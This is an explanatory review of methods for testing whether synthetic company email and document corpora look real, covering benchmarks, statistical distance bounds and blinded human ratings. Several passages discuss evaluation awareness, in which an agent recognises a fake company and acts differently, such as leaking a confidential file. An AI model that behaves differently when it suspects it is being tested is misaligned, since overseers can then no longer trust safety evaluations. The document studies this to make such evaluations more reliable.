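# Methods for validating the realism of synthetic document and communication corpora

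## Synthetic company records and why their realism needs testing

A synthetic organizational corpus is a generated collection of emails, chat messages, documents, tickets and similar records from a fictional organization. Its builders decide who works there, what the company sells and what goes wrong, and a language model, usually controlled by an ordinary program, writes some or all of the text. Researchers build these corpora because software agents based on language models now read and act on company records, and testing the agents requires similar material. Companies rarely share their real records, which contain personal data and customers' secrets and could expose them to legal risk.

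Most of these corpora are used to test search and question answering. *EnterpriseRAG-Bench* (Sun, Rahmfeld and colleagues, 2026) contains about 500,000 generated documents from an invented AI company called Redwood Inference, spread over nine sources such as Slack, Gmail and Jira, along with 500 questions about them. *WINSYN* (Sutradhar, Krishnaswamy and colleagues, 2026) simulates a project team's email over several months. *CorporateBench* (Hamilton, Sun and colleagues, 2026) covers four invented firms, ranging from 12 to about 10,000 employees. Other corpora test whether agents can do office work as well as answer questions. *EmailBench* (Singh, Uniyal and colleagues, 2026), for example, has 206 email and calendar tasks built around 65 messages. Synthetic records are also used in security. In *OrgForge*, Flynt (2026) points out that testing tools for catching insider threats (employees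 who steal or leak data) requires records in which the tester already knows who the culprit is, and he has built a companion benchmark for this.

Agent safety tests use the same kind of material and depend on it more heavily. An evaluator gives an agent a mailbox and some tools, places a temptation or a conflict in the records, such as a concealed product defect or a colleague's password, and watches what the agent does. The result is good evidence of how the agent would behave at a real firm only if the agent treats the company as real. If it notices that the surroundings are fake, which researchers call evaluation awareness, it may behave well to satisfy the examiner or badly because it believes nobody can get hurt.

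Poor realism also harms the other uses, though less dramatically. If the documents in a search benchmark are unnaturally tidy, its scores do not predict performance on a customer's files. If one prompt produced the thief's messages and another produced everybody else's, an insider-threat detector may learn to distinguish the outputs of the two prompts instead of recognizing signs of theft.

### Kinds of realism

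Sutradhar and colleagues list several things that realism can mean, though they add that no list can be complete. They emphasize causal and logical structure most. For example, a customer writes in about a bug, a support agent raises it in a chat channel, and a developer opens a ticket. The three records have to agree, even though nothing in the files links them. On a larger scale, a chief executive announces a goal, departments start projects, a product ships, and incident reports follow. They compare this structure to that of a story or a play, which has characters with aims, events that cause other events, and no holes in the plot.

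Statistical realism concerns measurable features, such as the length of messages and sentences, how quickly people reply, and how much tone and personality vary. Pragmatic realism concerns what people mean beyond what they write. For example, "Sounds good", sent to everyone on a thread, commits the sender and closes the discussion, while an unanswered email may mean that a plan was dropped. Survival bias concerns which records exist. A real archive has gaps because it keeps emails but not hallway conversations, though some emails refer to those conversations, such as one that begins "as we agreed this morning".

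A thread can do well on one of these and badly on another. For example, at an invented distributor of machine parts, a buyer named Hollis asks Ferrante, the warehouse manager, at 9:00 on Tuesday whether 400 brackets will cover October. At 10:00 Ferrante answers that they need 550 for October because the Leeds order grew by 150. At 11:00 Hollis thanks him, repeats the figures and the reason, and asks Quist in finance to approve the larger purchase. At 12:00 Quist approves it, citing the Leeds order. Each message is about 90 words long, with a greeting and a full signature.

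The thread's causal structure is sound. Every reply follows its question, the arithmetic holds, and the person with the authority gives the approval. The statistics are very unrealistic, with four messages of equal length sent exactly an hour apart. The pragmatics are also poor, since colleagues at a small distributor do not explain the Leeds order to one another three times in a morning. A writer could fix both faults by having Ferrante reply "550, Leeds" on Wednesday afternoon and having Quist stay silent until Hollis chases him. But if Quist's approval of 550 kept its Tuesday timestamp, it would come before Ferrante's reply, and the thread would no longer make sense even though it sounded like real mail.

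### Single records and whole collections

That example concerns a handful of messages, but a corpus may hold hundreds of thousands. Item-level realism is whether a single message or document could pass for real, and corpus-level realism is whether the whole collection could, including its repetitions, links, timing and gaps.

Documents that are convincing individually can still form an unconvincing collection, as Sun and colleagues found in a small experiment. They gave a language model only an overview of the company and had it write 100 documents. A second model judged more than 40% of them to be very similar to another document in the set. The rate varied with the model and its settings, but the problem persisted until they made the generator follow a tree of topics and subtopics. A reader might suspect nothing after opening one of these documents but would start to notice the repetition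 after opening twenty.

Gruenbaum, Zavida and colleagues (2026) report a worse case in *Generating a Consistent Enterprise with Era by Eon*. An older version of the generator that their company, Eon, offers as a service assembled 74,167 lines of recorded calls for one invented firm from 42 fixed sentences. The most common sentence appeared 2,936 times. After they rewrote the generator, the same firm had 19,794 distinct lines, and the most common line still appeared 631 times.

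Volume is also a property of the whole corpus, so editing individual messages cannot make it realistic. The smallest corpus of Sutradhar and colleagues has 127 emails for 22 employees over 117 days, or about one email a day for the entire team. The largest firm in *CorporateBench* has 10,210 employees and 232,692 documents for a quarter of a year, or about 23 documents per employee, including calendar entries and meeting agendas. These sizes may suit a question-answering benchmark, but an agent that lists an inbox by date could find them odd without judging the writing style.

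Item-level faults matter for a different reason, since a single one may reveal that a corpus is synthetic. Sun and colleagues describe several in their own corpus, including timestamps that fall on recognizable numbers like 123456789, companies called "ACME" or some variant, and chat threads that stay on topic, whereas real colleagues digress, misunderstand each other and interrupt. They regard the odd timestamps and names as cosmetic, which seems fair for a search benchmark, although they concede that such artifacts could give a search system unintended clues. In a safety test, an agent may read hundreds of files in a session, and a single company called ACME could be enough for it to recognize the records as synthetic.

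### The real archives available for comparison

A tester needs a set of real records, called a reference corpus, to judge how far a synthetic corpus departs from real ones. Researchers outside large companies have two main candidates.

The Enron corpus holds about 500,000 emails from some 150 employees of the American energy trader that collapsed in 2001. It comes from company mail that the US energy regulator released. The Linguistic Data Consortium has distributed the Avocado Research Email Collection since 2015. Those emails come from a defunct technology company whose real name the consortium withholds.

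Each archive describes one company, and neither is typical. Flynt reasonably calls Enron, a firm famous for fraud, a "pathological organizational context" and notes that its mail is now two decades old. Avocado is more recent but, like Enron, lacks the tickets, incident logs, customer databases and financial records that a modern corpus includes. The Enron material does extend slightly beyond email. *Finch*, a 2026 benchmark of finance and accounting work, draws on 15,000 Enron files, many of them spreadsheets, as well as the messages. But neither archive has workplace chat, so they contain nothing comparable to the Slack messages that make up more than half of the corpus of Sun and colleagues.

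The commonly used version of the Enron email corpus omits messages that former employees asked to have withdrawn, so some of its gaps come from later redaction rather than ordinary record loss. A generator tuned to match those gaps will also reproduce the effects of those removals.

Most language models have probably trained on the Enron emails, which have been on the open web for about twenty years and are included by name in the Pile, a public training set from 2020. A model that correctly identifies an Enron message as real may therefore be relying on memorized text, and so may a model that writes convincing Enron-like mail. Some builders of synthetic corpora also borrow from Enron deliberately. Singh and colleagues took business themes and working relationships from it, and Hamilton and colleagues modeled the structure of their emails on it, so comparing either corpus with Enron would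 partly mean comparing a copy with its original.

Private companies hold better reference material. Ma, Waters and colleagues (2026), at the data company Turing, built the benchmark CompanyBench from the historical records of a real financial technology firm, including its chat, tickets, email and documents. A builder with access to such records could run a comparison privately and publish only the numbers. Sun and colleagues did roughly this with their own employer's files.

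### What corpus builders check today

Most of the checking that builders report concerns agreement within the corpus. Flynt has gone furthest in this direction. In OrgForge a conventional program decides every fact, such as who is on call, when a server fails and why, and writes each one to an event log. The language model only turns those facts into prose. Flynt then compared the prose with the log for ten incidents, with about 20 documents each, using the score

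F = 0.35 E + 0.45 N + 0.20 Q

E is the share of the logged people and identifiers that the text mentions. N measures how strongly the text implies the logged facts, according to a model trained to recognize implication, and Q measures the agreement of numbers to within 15%. The OrgForge documents scored 0.9962 out of 1.

Flynt also had a language model write documents directly from a brief about each incident, and these scored about 0.54. The size of the gap should be treated with some caution because Flynt scored the OrgForge text against the event log and the other text against the brief, with 20 documents per incident in one case and five in the other. Comparing the two baselines is more informative. When the model wrote each document separately, agreement on names and ticket numbers was 0.65. When it could see the earlier documents, agreement rose to 0.85, but fidelity to the facts hardly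 changed, from 0.53 to 0.54. Flynt attributes this to mistakes in early documents spreading to later ones, which produces records that are consistent with one another but wrong.

Coherence does not guarantee accuracy, and Flynt's design handles that problem well. But the figure of 0.9962 measures how faithfully a model repeats facts that a program has just put into its prompt, and it involves no real company's records.

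Sutradhar and colleagues also work from a hidden plan. They expand a short narrative into a staff list, then into projects, tasks and daily diaries, and finally into emails. After each stage, programs and language models check the output and send faulty parts back for revision. A typical fault is what they call a future leak, in which a project description refers to something that has not happened yet. They say that they emphasize causal structure, do not explicitly account for statistical or pragmatic realism, and have not measured how similar their emails are to actual enterprise data.

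*CorporateBench* uses similar checks. It validates its simulated world against an ontology, a formal schema of what kinds of people, projects and meetings may exist and how they may relate, and derives the answers to its questions from database queries that people verified by hand. These checks help keep the answer key accurate, but the dataset's public page includes no comparison of the generated mail with real mail, such as the Enron emails.

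Of these four, only Sun and colleagues compared their corpus with real company records. They used a model to convert documents into embeddings, lists of numbers that are close together for texts with similar meanings. They measured closeness by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. They took three such measurements on their own corpus, on part of the internal data of Onyx (the AI software company where most of them work), and on BrowseComp-Plus, a collection of documents from the open web.

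| Average cosine similarity | Synthetic corpus | Onyx company data | Web documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| A document and its ten nearest neighbors | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.69 |
| Two documents in the same topic cluster | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.29 |
| Two documents in different clusters | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.20 |

The synthetic corpus clearly resembles company data more than it does web data. The top row shows what looks like an exact match, but Sun and colleagues also show that this number rises as a corpus grows, so the match may reflect the sizes of the two collections as much as their contents. In the bottom row, the synthetic documents are too alike across topics, which Sun and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of getting a model to write the peripheral and off-topic material that fills real shared drives. Data from only one real company cannot establish whether a difference of 0.14 is large. Comparing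 a second real company with Onyx in the same way would show how much two genuine firms differ.

### Why a consistent corpus can still be unrealistic

A synthetic corpus can pass every consistency check and still differ from real data. *SynthCorp* (Zhang, Garg and colleagues, 2026) generates company databases along with the policies and memos that explain them. Its invented bank passed all the paper's rule-based checks, with no broken links between tables and no events out of schedule. The paper then compared the invented bank's transactions with about a million real ones from a Czech bank, which the generator had never used. Some features matched closely, such as the share of transactions that fell on a weekend, which was 28.3% in the synthetic data and 29.1% in the real data. Others differed more. The busiest fifth of accounts made 29% of the synthetic transactions but 37% of the real ones,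 and the total variation distance between the two mixes of transaction codes was between 0.37 and 0.45. This distance is the largest difference in probability that two sources assign to any one event, and it ranges from 0 for identical sources to 1 for sources that never overlap.

This evidence concerns tables, not prose, and part of the mismatch comes from the reference data. The real bank's records date from the 1990s, when card withdrawals were rare, while the synthetic bank's records follow 2026 practices. Comparisons of modern synthetic email with the Enron emails have the same ambiguity, because differences may reflect the age of the real data rather than a lack of realism in the synthetic data.

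A synthetic corpus can also score well because its builders test it against their own assumptions. Gruenbaum and colleagues set thirteen statistical targets for business data, ten from industry figures or general knowledge of how such data behaves and three from estimates. They used these targets both to generate the data and to grade it. Across 23 invented companies, the average grade rose from 60.3 to 99.1 when they turned on the features meant to add realism. They acknowledge that if a target is wrong, the data will be wrong and the scorecard will not detect the error. A separate detector of telltale patterns flagged 55.2% of records in the old version and none in the new. But they have not calibrated it on a large body of real company records, so nobody knows how many of a real firm's records it would flag.

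Real archives are inconsistent. People misremember figures, file documents in the wrong folder, reverse decisions without telling anyone, and leave questions unanswered for no reason that a later reader could find. A mail server with a wrong clock can date a reply before the question it answers. Sutradhar and colleagues allow contradictions but require the corpus to record and explain every reversal. That rule is sensible for a benchmark that needs correct answers, but it is hard to reconcile with their own point about survival bias, because people in real offices often explain a reversal only aloud, and the archive then contains just the two conflicting decisions.

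Builders of synthetic records deliberately plant flaws to make them more realistic. Sun and colleagues misfile documents and add near-duplicates with altered facts, Gruenbaum and colleagues put errors into 3% of records, and Flynt has about 15% of customer emails go astray. This helps, but the builder may choose the wrong kind of flaw or the wrong rate. Real errors also cluster in some places and are absent from others. A bank's balances have to be right, and in the Czech bank's data every account balance reconciles with its transactions, but in the synthetic version by Zhang and colleagues about 8% of the daily balances do not.

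Checks within a synthetic corpus cannot establish that it resembles real records. A tester needs real records, or people who know them well, to try to tell the two apart. Probability theory supplies an exact standard for this task. In blinded ratings, people judge records without knowing which are real. In statistical comparison, the tester measures features such as message length and reply time in both corpora and calculates how far apart they are. A trained classifier learns from labeled examples to separate real text from synthetic text, and its accuracy on new examples shows how much difference it found. A language-model judge also tries to tell real from synthetic, but without special training, and it can assess single records or the full record of an agent's session. Behavioral tests examine whether an agent acts the same way on synthetic data as on matching real data.

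## What it means for a corpus to be indistinguishable from a real one

### The realism game

Digital forensics has an exact definition of realism. Students and toolmakers in the field practice on disk images, which are complete copies of a computer's storage. Real images contain private data, so instructors build synthetic ones around invented crimes. In *A metrics-based look at disk images*, Voigt, Freiling and Hargreaves (2025) took their definition of realism from cryptography, where an encryption method is considered secure if an attacker cannot tell an encrypted message from a random string. They likewise define realism through a game, in which synthetic disk images are realistic if a determined opponent cannot tell them from real ones.

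A prover builds a set of synthetic images and claims that they are realistic. A verifier, who may study as much real data as it likes beforehand, tries to prove the claim wrong. Each round has three steps:

1. A black box picks one image at random, either from the synthetic set or from a set of real ones.
2. The verifier asks for measurements of the image, such as its number of files. The box answers only if the feature is on a list of allowed features.
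3. The verifier declares the image real or synthetic, and wins the round if it is right.

If the verifier wins w of n rounds, its advantage is

α = |w/n − 1/2|

The synthetic images count as realistic, with respect to the allowed features, if α approaches 0 as the rounds continue or stays below a small threshold. The formula assumes that real and synthetic images come up equally often. If the box drew from a pool of 90 synthetic images and 10 real ones, a verifier could win 90% of the rounds by always answering "synthetic".

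Because the advantage is an absolute value, scoring well below chance also counts as telling the two apart. A verifier that wins only 20 rounds in 100 has an advantage of 0.3, the same as one that wins 80, because anyone who reversed its answers would be right 80% of the time. A judge of company mail could easily score this low by taking the typos and curt replies in real mail for signs of a careless forgery. Such a score would matter in a safety test too, since an agent that mistook real firms for tests and tests for real firms could behave differently in the two. The absolute value also means that luck alone pushes the advantage above 0. A verifier that guesses at random for 100 rounds has an advantage of about 0.04 on average, so the threshold has to allow for the number of rounds.

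Any two disk images differ somewhere, as Voigt and colleagues point out in their conference slides, so the game has to compare sets of images and the distribution of values within them. The list of allowed features also lets an instructor exclude whatever an exercise tells students to ignore, such as traces of the virtual machine used to build the image. The same data can therefore pass with one list and fail with another. In the thread about the 400 brackets, a verifier who could check only the arithmetic and the order of events would find nothing wrong. A verifier who could also check the timestamps would see four messages exactly an hour apart. Because a verifier can ignore any added feature, data that are realistic on a long list are also realistic on any part of it, but the reverse is not always true.

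Realism in this sense also depends on the verifier. Voigt and colleagues say that the prover wins if even the verifier's best strategy is no better than guessing, and they allow the verifier unlimited computing power. But their formula counts the wins of only one particular verifier. Cryptographers can often rule out better strategies with a proof, usually one that assumes some mathematical problem is hard, but no such proof exists for office email. A single successful verifier refutes a claim of realism, but an unsuccessful one may have lacked the right knowledge. For example, a reviewer who has never worked in a warehouse may miss what Ferrante would spot at once.

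To apply the game to a company, testers must also decide what counts as one item, such as an email, a thread, a mailbox or the whole firm. The Enron archive has many single emails, but the public archives cover only two whole firms, too few for a game of many rounds. Testers must therefore mostly use messages or threads, which measures item-level realism and leaves corpus-level realism largely untested.

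### The best possible guess

The total variation distance (TV) between the real and synthetic sources determines how well the best verifier can do. Let E be the set of items that a verifier calls synthetic. Let Q(E) be the probability that a synthetic item falls in E, and P(E) the probability that a real one does. The verifier is right about a share Q(E) of the synthetic items and a share 1 − P(E) of the real ones. With equal numbers of each,

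accuracy = ½ Q(E) + ½ (1 − P(E)) = ½ + ½ (Q(E) − P(E))

The best verifier chooses E to make Q(E) − P(E) as large as possible. That maximum is the TV, by definition, so

best accuracy = ½ + TV/2

In the realism game, a verifier's largest possible advantage is TV/2, where TV is the total variation distance between the real and synthetic sources. The verifier reaches it by calling an item synthetic whenever the synthetic source was more likely than the real one to produce that item. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, state the same result as a limit on errors, where the rate of real items called synthetic plus the rate of synthetic items called real cannot be less than 1 − TV.

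Suppose a generator puts the phrase "with full visibility across teams" in 10% of its messages, real employees never write it, and the messages are otherwise alike. The total variation distance (TV) is then 0.1. The best verifier answers "synthetic" when it sees the phrase and "real" otherwise, and is right 55% of the time. Most testers would consider that a good result for the generator.

The formula also converts a discriminator's accuracy into a lower bound on the TV. If a discriminator is right 70% of the time over a large sample, the TV must be at least 0.4. If it is right 50% of the time, the lower bound is 0, which is true of any two distributions. Testing a discriminator therefore never gives an upper bound on the TV.

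Calculating the TV directly is infeasible for text because the number of possible messages grows exponentially with their length. In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) instead sorted all tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes) into five groups and compared sequences of groups. They found that the estimated distance between web text and the output of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, shrank as the model got larger. However, merging tokens into groups discards information, which can reduce the TV but never increase it. The result therefore makes it plausible that better models come closer to human text but does not prove it.

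A tester who compares features one at a time discards information in the same way. For example, half of all messages might be short and half might be sent in the evening, in both the real and the synthetic corpus. In the real corpus, the short messages are exactly the evening ones, because people answer from their phones then, while in the synthetic corpus length and hour are unrelated. Each feature has the same distribution in both corpora, but the joint distributions have a TV of 0.5, so a verifier who looks at both features is right 75% of the time.

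The accuracy formula applies when a judge sees items one at a time. In a forced choice, where the judge sees one real and one synthetic item together, the judge can score higher at the same TV. Suppose that 10% of the real messages also carry a legal disclaimer that the generator never writes. The TV is still 0.1, and the best accuracy on single messages is still 55%. But in a pair, either the phrase or the disclaimer reveals which message is synthetic. At least one of them appears in 19% of pairs, so a judge who guesses on the rest scores 59.5%.

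That is the highest score possible at this distance. Sadasivan and colleagues proved that

AUROC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a detector gives a random synthetic text a higher "synthetic" score than a random real one. This is equivalent to the detector's accuracy in a forced choice between the two texts. A score of 70% implies a total variation distance (TV) of at least 0.23 in a forced choice, but at least 0.4 when the judge sees items one at a time, so percentages from the two designs are not directly comparable.

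### From one message to fifty

An agent rarely reads just one message. If it reads fifty from the generator with the stock phrase, and each independently has a 10% chance of containing the phrase, the probability that none does is 0.9^50, or about 0.005. The TV between fifty synthetic messages and fifty real ones is therefore 1 − 0.9^50, or about 0.995, and the best accuracy rises from 55% to about 99.7%. The verifier can reach that accuracy with the same check for the phrase, applied to every message.

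A phrase that real people never use identifies a corpus as synthetic the first time it appears, so no other pair of sources with a TV of 0.1 can be told apart faster than this pair. A difference in habits takes longer to detect. If 55% of synthetic messages and 45% of real ones end with "Thanks", the TV is again 0.1, but a single "Thanks" doesn't prove that a corpus is synthetic, so the verifier has to count how often it appears across many messages.

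| Independent messages read | Best accuracy, phrase in 10% of synthetic and no real messages | Best accuracy, "Thanks" in 55% of synthetic and 45% of real messages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 55% |
| 10 | 83% | 62% |
| 50 | 99.7% | 76% |
| 200 | over 99.9% | 92% |
| 750 | over 99.9% | 99.7% |

Two generators can get the same score on single messages but differ greatly when judged on a whole mailbox. This is a good reason to examine which cues a discriminator used as well as how often it was right.

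Chakraborty and colleagues give the general rule. For n independent samples, the TV approaches 1 exponentially, roughly as 1 − exp(−nC), where C is a quantity called the Chernoff information that measures how quickly evidence accumulates. It is about 0.105 for the stock phrase and 0.005 for "Thanks". They also derive the number of samples that the best detector needs to reach an AUROC of ε, which is of the order of

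(1/TV²) × log(1/(1 − ε))

They present the formula as a requirement, but it is better read as a number that is always enough, up to a constant factor. The stock phrase shows that a detector sometimes needs far fewer, on the order of 1/TV.

This result was a reply to Sadasivan and colleagues, who had argued from their AUROC limit that detection would become less reliable as models improved. By their formula, a TV below 0.2 keeps even the best detector's AUROC below 0.7. Chakraborty and colleagues accept the formula but object that a detector often has more than one text to examine, such as all the posts from a social media account. The survey *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) describes both results, which are compatible. Detection is difficult for a teacher with one short essay, as Sadasivan and colleagues describe, but easy for an agent that can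 examine all the documents on an invented company's shared drive.

Chakraborty and colleagues tested their claim on news articles and encyclopedia passages, using simple classifiers that look only at which words a text contains. The AUROC rose from 73% with one passage to 97% with two from the same source. If the one-passage classifier had been the best possible, a second independent passage could not have raised the AUROC quite that far, so the 73% probably understated how different the texts were. The synthetic passages came from models from 2023 or earlier, including GPT-2. Current models may well leave fewer traces in each message, but those traces add up across messages in the same way whichever model is used.

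It does depend on the samples being independent, and company records are not. Suppose 10% of the invented employees use the stock phrase in every message and the other 90% never use it. Fifty messages from one employee are then no more informative than one, and the best accuracy stays at 55%. Fifty messages from fifty employees bring it back to 99.7%. Chakraborty and colleagues give a second formula for this case, in which the number of samples needed grows with the size of each group of related texts and with how strongly the texts in a group are related.

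Dependence between messages can also help the verifier, which their formula leaves out. If a generator picks one real email at random and copies it fifty times, each message is a perfect sample of real mail and the TV for a single message is 0, but anyone who reads two of them will notice the repetition. The 42 fixed sentences in the old call records of Gruenbaum and colleagues are a milder version of the same fault. The TV of a whole corpus therefore can't be calculated from single messages alone. It may be lower than the formula for independent messages gives, because messages with the same quirks add less new evidence, or higher, because the repetition is itself evidence.

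### What the distance implies for behavior

For a safety test, the main attraction of TV is that it limits how differently an agent can behave. Take any action, such as forwarding a confidential file to a competitor. Let b(real) be the probability that the agent does it at a real company and b(synthetic) the probability that it does it at an invented one, with the same instructions and tools. Then

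|b(synthetic) − b(real)| ≤ TV

where the TV covers everything the agent reads before it acts. If the agent chooses which files to open, it is safe to use the TV of everything it could have opened.

The proof treats the agent as a verifier. The agent works in a company that is real or synthetic with equal probability, and we count forwarding the file as the answer "synthetic" and not forwarding it as the answer "real". By the same calculation as before, these answers are right with probability ½ + ½ (b(synthetic) − b(real)). No verifier can be right with probability greater than ½ + TV/2, so b(synthetic) − b(real) cannot exceed the TV. If the agent forwards the file more often at the real company, swapping the two answers gives the same limit on the difference.

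The result holds for every action and every agent, including future ones. If the total variation distance over a whole session were 0.05 and an agent leaked the file in 2% of synthetic runs, it would leak it in at most 7% of real ones, a bound that an evaluator could include in a safety report.

The limit becomes useless after a few dozen documents. With the stock phrase and fifty independent messages, the TV is 0.995, so a leak rate of 2% in the test is compatible with almost any rate at a real firm. To keep the TV at 0.05, the phrase could appear in no more than about one message in a thousand over fifty messages, or one in ten thousand over 500. Ordinary judging could hardly confirm differences that small. At a TV of 0.001, the best accuracy on single messages is 50.05%, and a tester would need about four million judgments to measure one judge's accuracy that precisely. Even that would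 establish only a lower bound on the TV, and the limit on behavior requires an upper bound, so even an excellent result on a discrimination test does not provide the guarantee.

A large total variation (TV) distance between synthetic and real corpora does not mean that an agent will behave differently on them. Suppose that every synthetic message has an even identification number, while half of real messages have odd ones. After fifty messages, a discriminator that checks the numbers can almost certainly tell whether the corpus is synthetic. An agent that never looks at the numbers will act exactly as it would at a real firm, and so will an agent that notices the pattern but attaches no significance to it. A successful discriminator has found a difference that an agent could use. Equivalence tests examine whether the agent does use it by comparing its conduct on the two kinds of data.

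Such a result may not carry over to other tasks or models. Odd numbering might not affect how an agent summarizes an inbox, but it might affect what the agent does when it finds a colleague's password in a convenient place. The agent's successor might notice the numbering immediately. The limit from total variation (TV) distance is worth knowing because it would cover all these cases, even though it is impractical to establish.

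### Realism in general or fitness for a use

Göbel, Baier and Breitinger (2023) argue in *Data for Digital Forensics* that the question of how realistic synthetic data are is dispensable. First, they say, simulated data are already realistic in their own way. A program that boots an operating system, loads the drivers, runs some software and then copies the memory has produced a valid snapshot of a running computer. Second, different uses need different things. Someone testing a forensic tool wants edge cases and a complete record of what the data contain, which real data seldom offer. A lecturer wants a slightly different case for each student to prevent copying.

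The argument that data is realistic because real systems produced it works well for disk images but only partly for company records. If a builder sends synthetic emails through a real mail server, the routing information is genuine, but an order for brackets is still invented if no buyer needed them. Forensic datasets are also starting to include invented content. *Addressing the dataset gap problem with Generative AI* (Plankl, Göbel and Baier, 2026) still holds that the field needs both real and synthetic data, but it uses language models to write the scenarios and some of the artifacts, and it lists invented facts among the risks. Running a model-written scenario on a real operating system does not show that the scenario itself is realistic.

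Göbel and colleagues also concede more than their title suggests. They propose asking how a synthetic dataset differs from a similar real one, for example in background noise, ordinary wear and tear, and unpredictability. For machine learning, they want synthetic data to be extremely close to real data, particularly when the output is hard to check. An investigator can see whether a program has reassembled a fragmented photograph correctly, but not whether it has named the right author of an anonymous text. Most questions about how an agent would behave at a real company are similarly hard to check.

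Glasser and Lindauer had reached a similar view ten years earlier in *Bridging the Gap* (2013), which describes how they produced the well-known CERT insider-threat data for a research program of the US defense agency DARPA. They had to simulate activity logs from all the workstations of a large organization over 500 days, with a few malicious employees among the rest. They concluded that synthetic data are realistic only in the respects that somebody specified, built in and tested, and that the choice of those respects should depend on the system under test (the program that will use the data). For example, synthetic census forms for a handwriting reader need only have writing in the right boxes, even if the answers are nonsense. If the software also checks that a person's answers agree with one another, the answers must be consistent too.

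Glasser and Lindauer followed this principle when they generated text. They expected the detection teams to run topic analysis, so their first emails and web pages were random collections of words, weighted by topic using Wikipedia articles. Nobody would have mistaken such an email for a real one, but it was adequate for topic analysis. When the teams wanted to study sentiment and other subtleties, the text did not work well enough, even after whole sentences replaced the single words.

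The researchers on the program noticed that the network of relationships lacked statistical regularities found in many real social networks. Glasser and Lindauer reproduced three of these in the friendships among the employees, but adding reporting lines and project teams hid them. They also deliberately added inconsistencies to the synthetic data, but the real data that the program eventually used was much messier, and in different places.

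Glasser and Lindauer distinguish between confirming that a system works and exploring how the world works. Synthetic logs can be used to confirm that a detector flags the 0.1% of employees who use USB drives most, but not to find out whether those employees are more likely to be thieves, because the builders invented all the thieves in the data. Agent safety tests do both. Checking that a monitor raises an alarm when an agent emails a password is confirmation, and fairly crude records may be good enough for it. Finding out whether the agent would email the password at a real firm is exploration. This is harder than the USB case in one respect, because an agent might behave differently if it recognizes that the employees are fictional, whereas an insider-threat detector would not.

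Voigt and colleagues agree that realism should not be the only criterion, and note that deliberately odd disk images are vital for testing tools. They still think realism deserves a definition, and their list of allowed features reconciles it with fitness for use. In an earlier poster, Voigt, Freiling and Hargreaves make this connection explicit by distinguishing three lists. Strong realism covers every feature, possible realism covers those a builder could match within legal and practical limits, and controlled realism covers only those a particular use requires. Controlled realism is very close to what Göbel and colleagues and Glasser and Lindauer ask for.

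Much of the dispute is therefore about who writes the list of features and when. A builder who writes it after seeing the results can leave off every feature that failed, and even one who writes it beforehand may satisfy it with little effort. Voigt and colleagues warn that somebody could raise a disk's file count by dumping random files on it, or lengthen its apparent history by changing the clock. Similarly, the builder of a synthetic company could add thousands of filler emails, which would correct the volume but make no sense to a reader. Voigt and colleagues therefore want measurements supplemented by judgments of whether the story is coherent.

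When a corpus is used to test how an agent behaves, everything the agent can read has to look real, including file names, message headers and tool output. A lecturer using a synthetic corpus can ask students to ignore traces of a virtual machine and expect most of them to do so. An evaluator cannot make a similar request of an agent, because asking it to ignore signs that the company is invented would tell it that the company is invented.

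## Blinded ratings by people

In blinded ratings, people try to tell synthetic documents from real ones without being told which are which. They can notice faults that nobody thought to measure, such as a warehouse manager who apologizes too much. But the results depend heavily on the wording of the question, the choice of raters and the number of judgments.

### Three ways to ask the question

In a rating-scale test, people see one record at a time and score its realism, usually from 1 (clearly fake) to 5 (clearly real). The tester compares the average score of the synthetic records with that of the real ones. A score of 4.2 means little without this comparison, because some raters are generous and some genuine emails look strange. The average can also look good when a few records are terrible. If 95% of messages score 4.4 and the other 5% score 1, the average is still 4.2, but an agent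 that reads fifty random messages has a 92% chance of meeting at least one of the bad ones.

In a labeling test, people see one record at a time and call it real or synthetic. Let H be the share of synthetic records that they call synthetic, and F the share of real records that they call synthetic. As in the realism game, accuracy is ½ + ½ (H − F) with equal numbers of each, and H − F is a lower bound on the total variation distance (TV), apart from sampling error. H alone doesn't show that people can tell the records apart, because a rater who calls every record synthetic has an H of 1. Fiedler and Döpke report both rates in one of the 30 studies reviewed by Ramos (2026) in *Is it Cake or is it AI?*. University lecturers recognized 57% of AI-written academic texts and 64% of human ones. H is therefore 0.57 and F is 0.36, so accuracy is 60.5% and TV is at least 0.21.

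In a forced-choice test, a rater sees a real and a synthetic record side by side in random order and must pick the real one, so guessing scores 50% on average. A rater's tendency to suspect or trust records doesn't affect the score, because the rater can't call both fake or both real.

Comparing two synthetic records with each other cannot replace comparing synthetic records with real ones. Chen and Rudnicky (2014), in *Two-Stage Stochastic Natural Language Generation for Email Synthesis by Modeling Sender Style*, used Enron mail to build an early email generator for insider-threat data. They showed seven people 30 pairs of synthetic emails, with one email from each of two methods. Raters found the word-by-word method more natural in 46% of comparisons and the template method in 36%, but some remarked that neither email seemed to come from a human.

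Chen and Rudnicky also gave the same seven people five real emails from each of three Enron employees, then asked how likely each employee was to have written each of nine synthetic emails. The intended sender received 45% of the total score, compared with 33% expected by chance. Corpus builders could use the same design to test whether the employees of an invented company have recognizable voices.

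### Preparing the records and choosing the raters

The tester should draw records at random from both collections, because hand-picked examples show only the generator's best output. If some types of record are rare, the tester can draw a fixed number of each type, such as emails, tickets and chat messages, then weight the results by how common each type is.

Blinding means that raters can learn a record's origin only from the record itself. File names, fonts, the order of presentation and privacy edits can all reveal it. If the tester replaces the names in real emails with codes, raters will soon notice that only one kind of email contains codes. Substituting invented names in both the real and synthetic emails, using the same process, is better.

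Raters should know that some of the records are synthetic, as the verifier in the realism game does. In a small study by Kober and colleagues that Ramos reviews, people who knew that their chat partner might be an AI judged correctly 85% of the time, compared with 52% for people who did not know.

Raters can also succeed without judging the writing. If the real emails are all about gas pipelines and the synthetic ones are all about software, raters can go by topic. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, avoided this in a study of nonfiction articles. They gave a language model the title, subtitle, length and publication of each human article and had it write a counterpart. Raters saw the articles one at a time in random order and did not know that they came in pairs. A test of company email could match real and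 synthetic messages on the sender's job, the number of recipients, the position in the thread and the length.

Matching pairs on a feature prevents the verifier from using that feature. A generator that writes far too many long emails could therefore pass a test in which the two emails in each pair have the same length. A tester who cares about such differences also needs an unmatched test.

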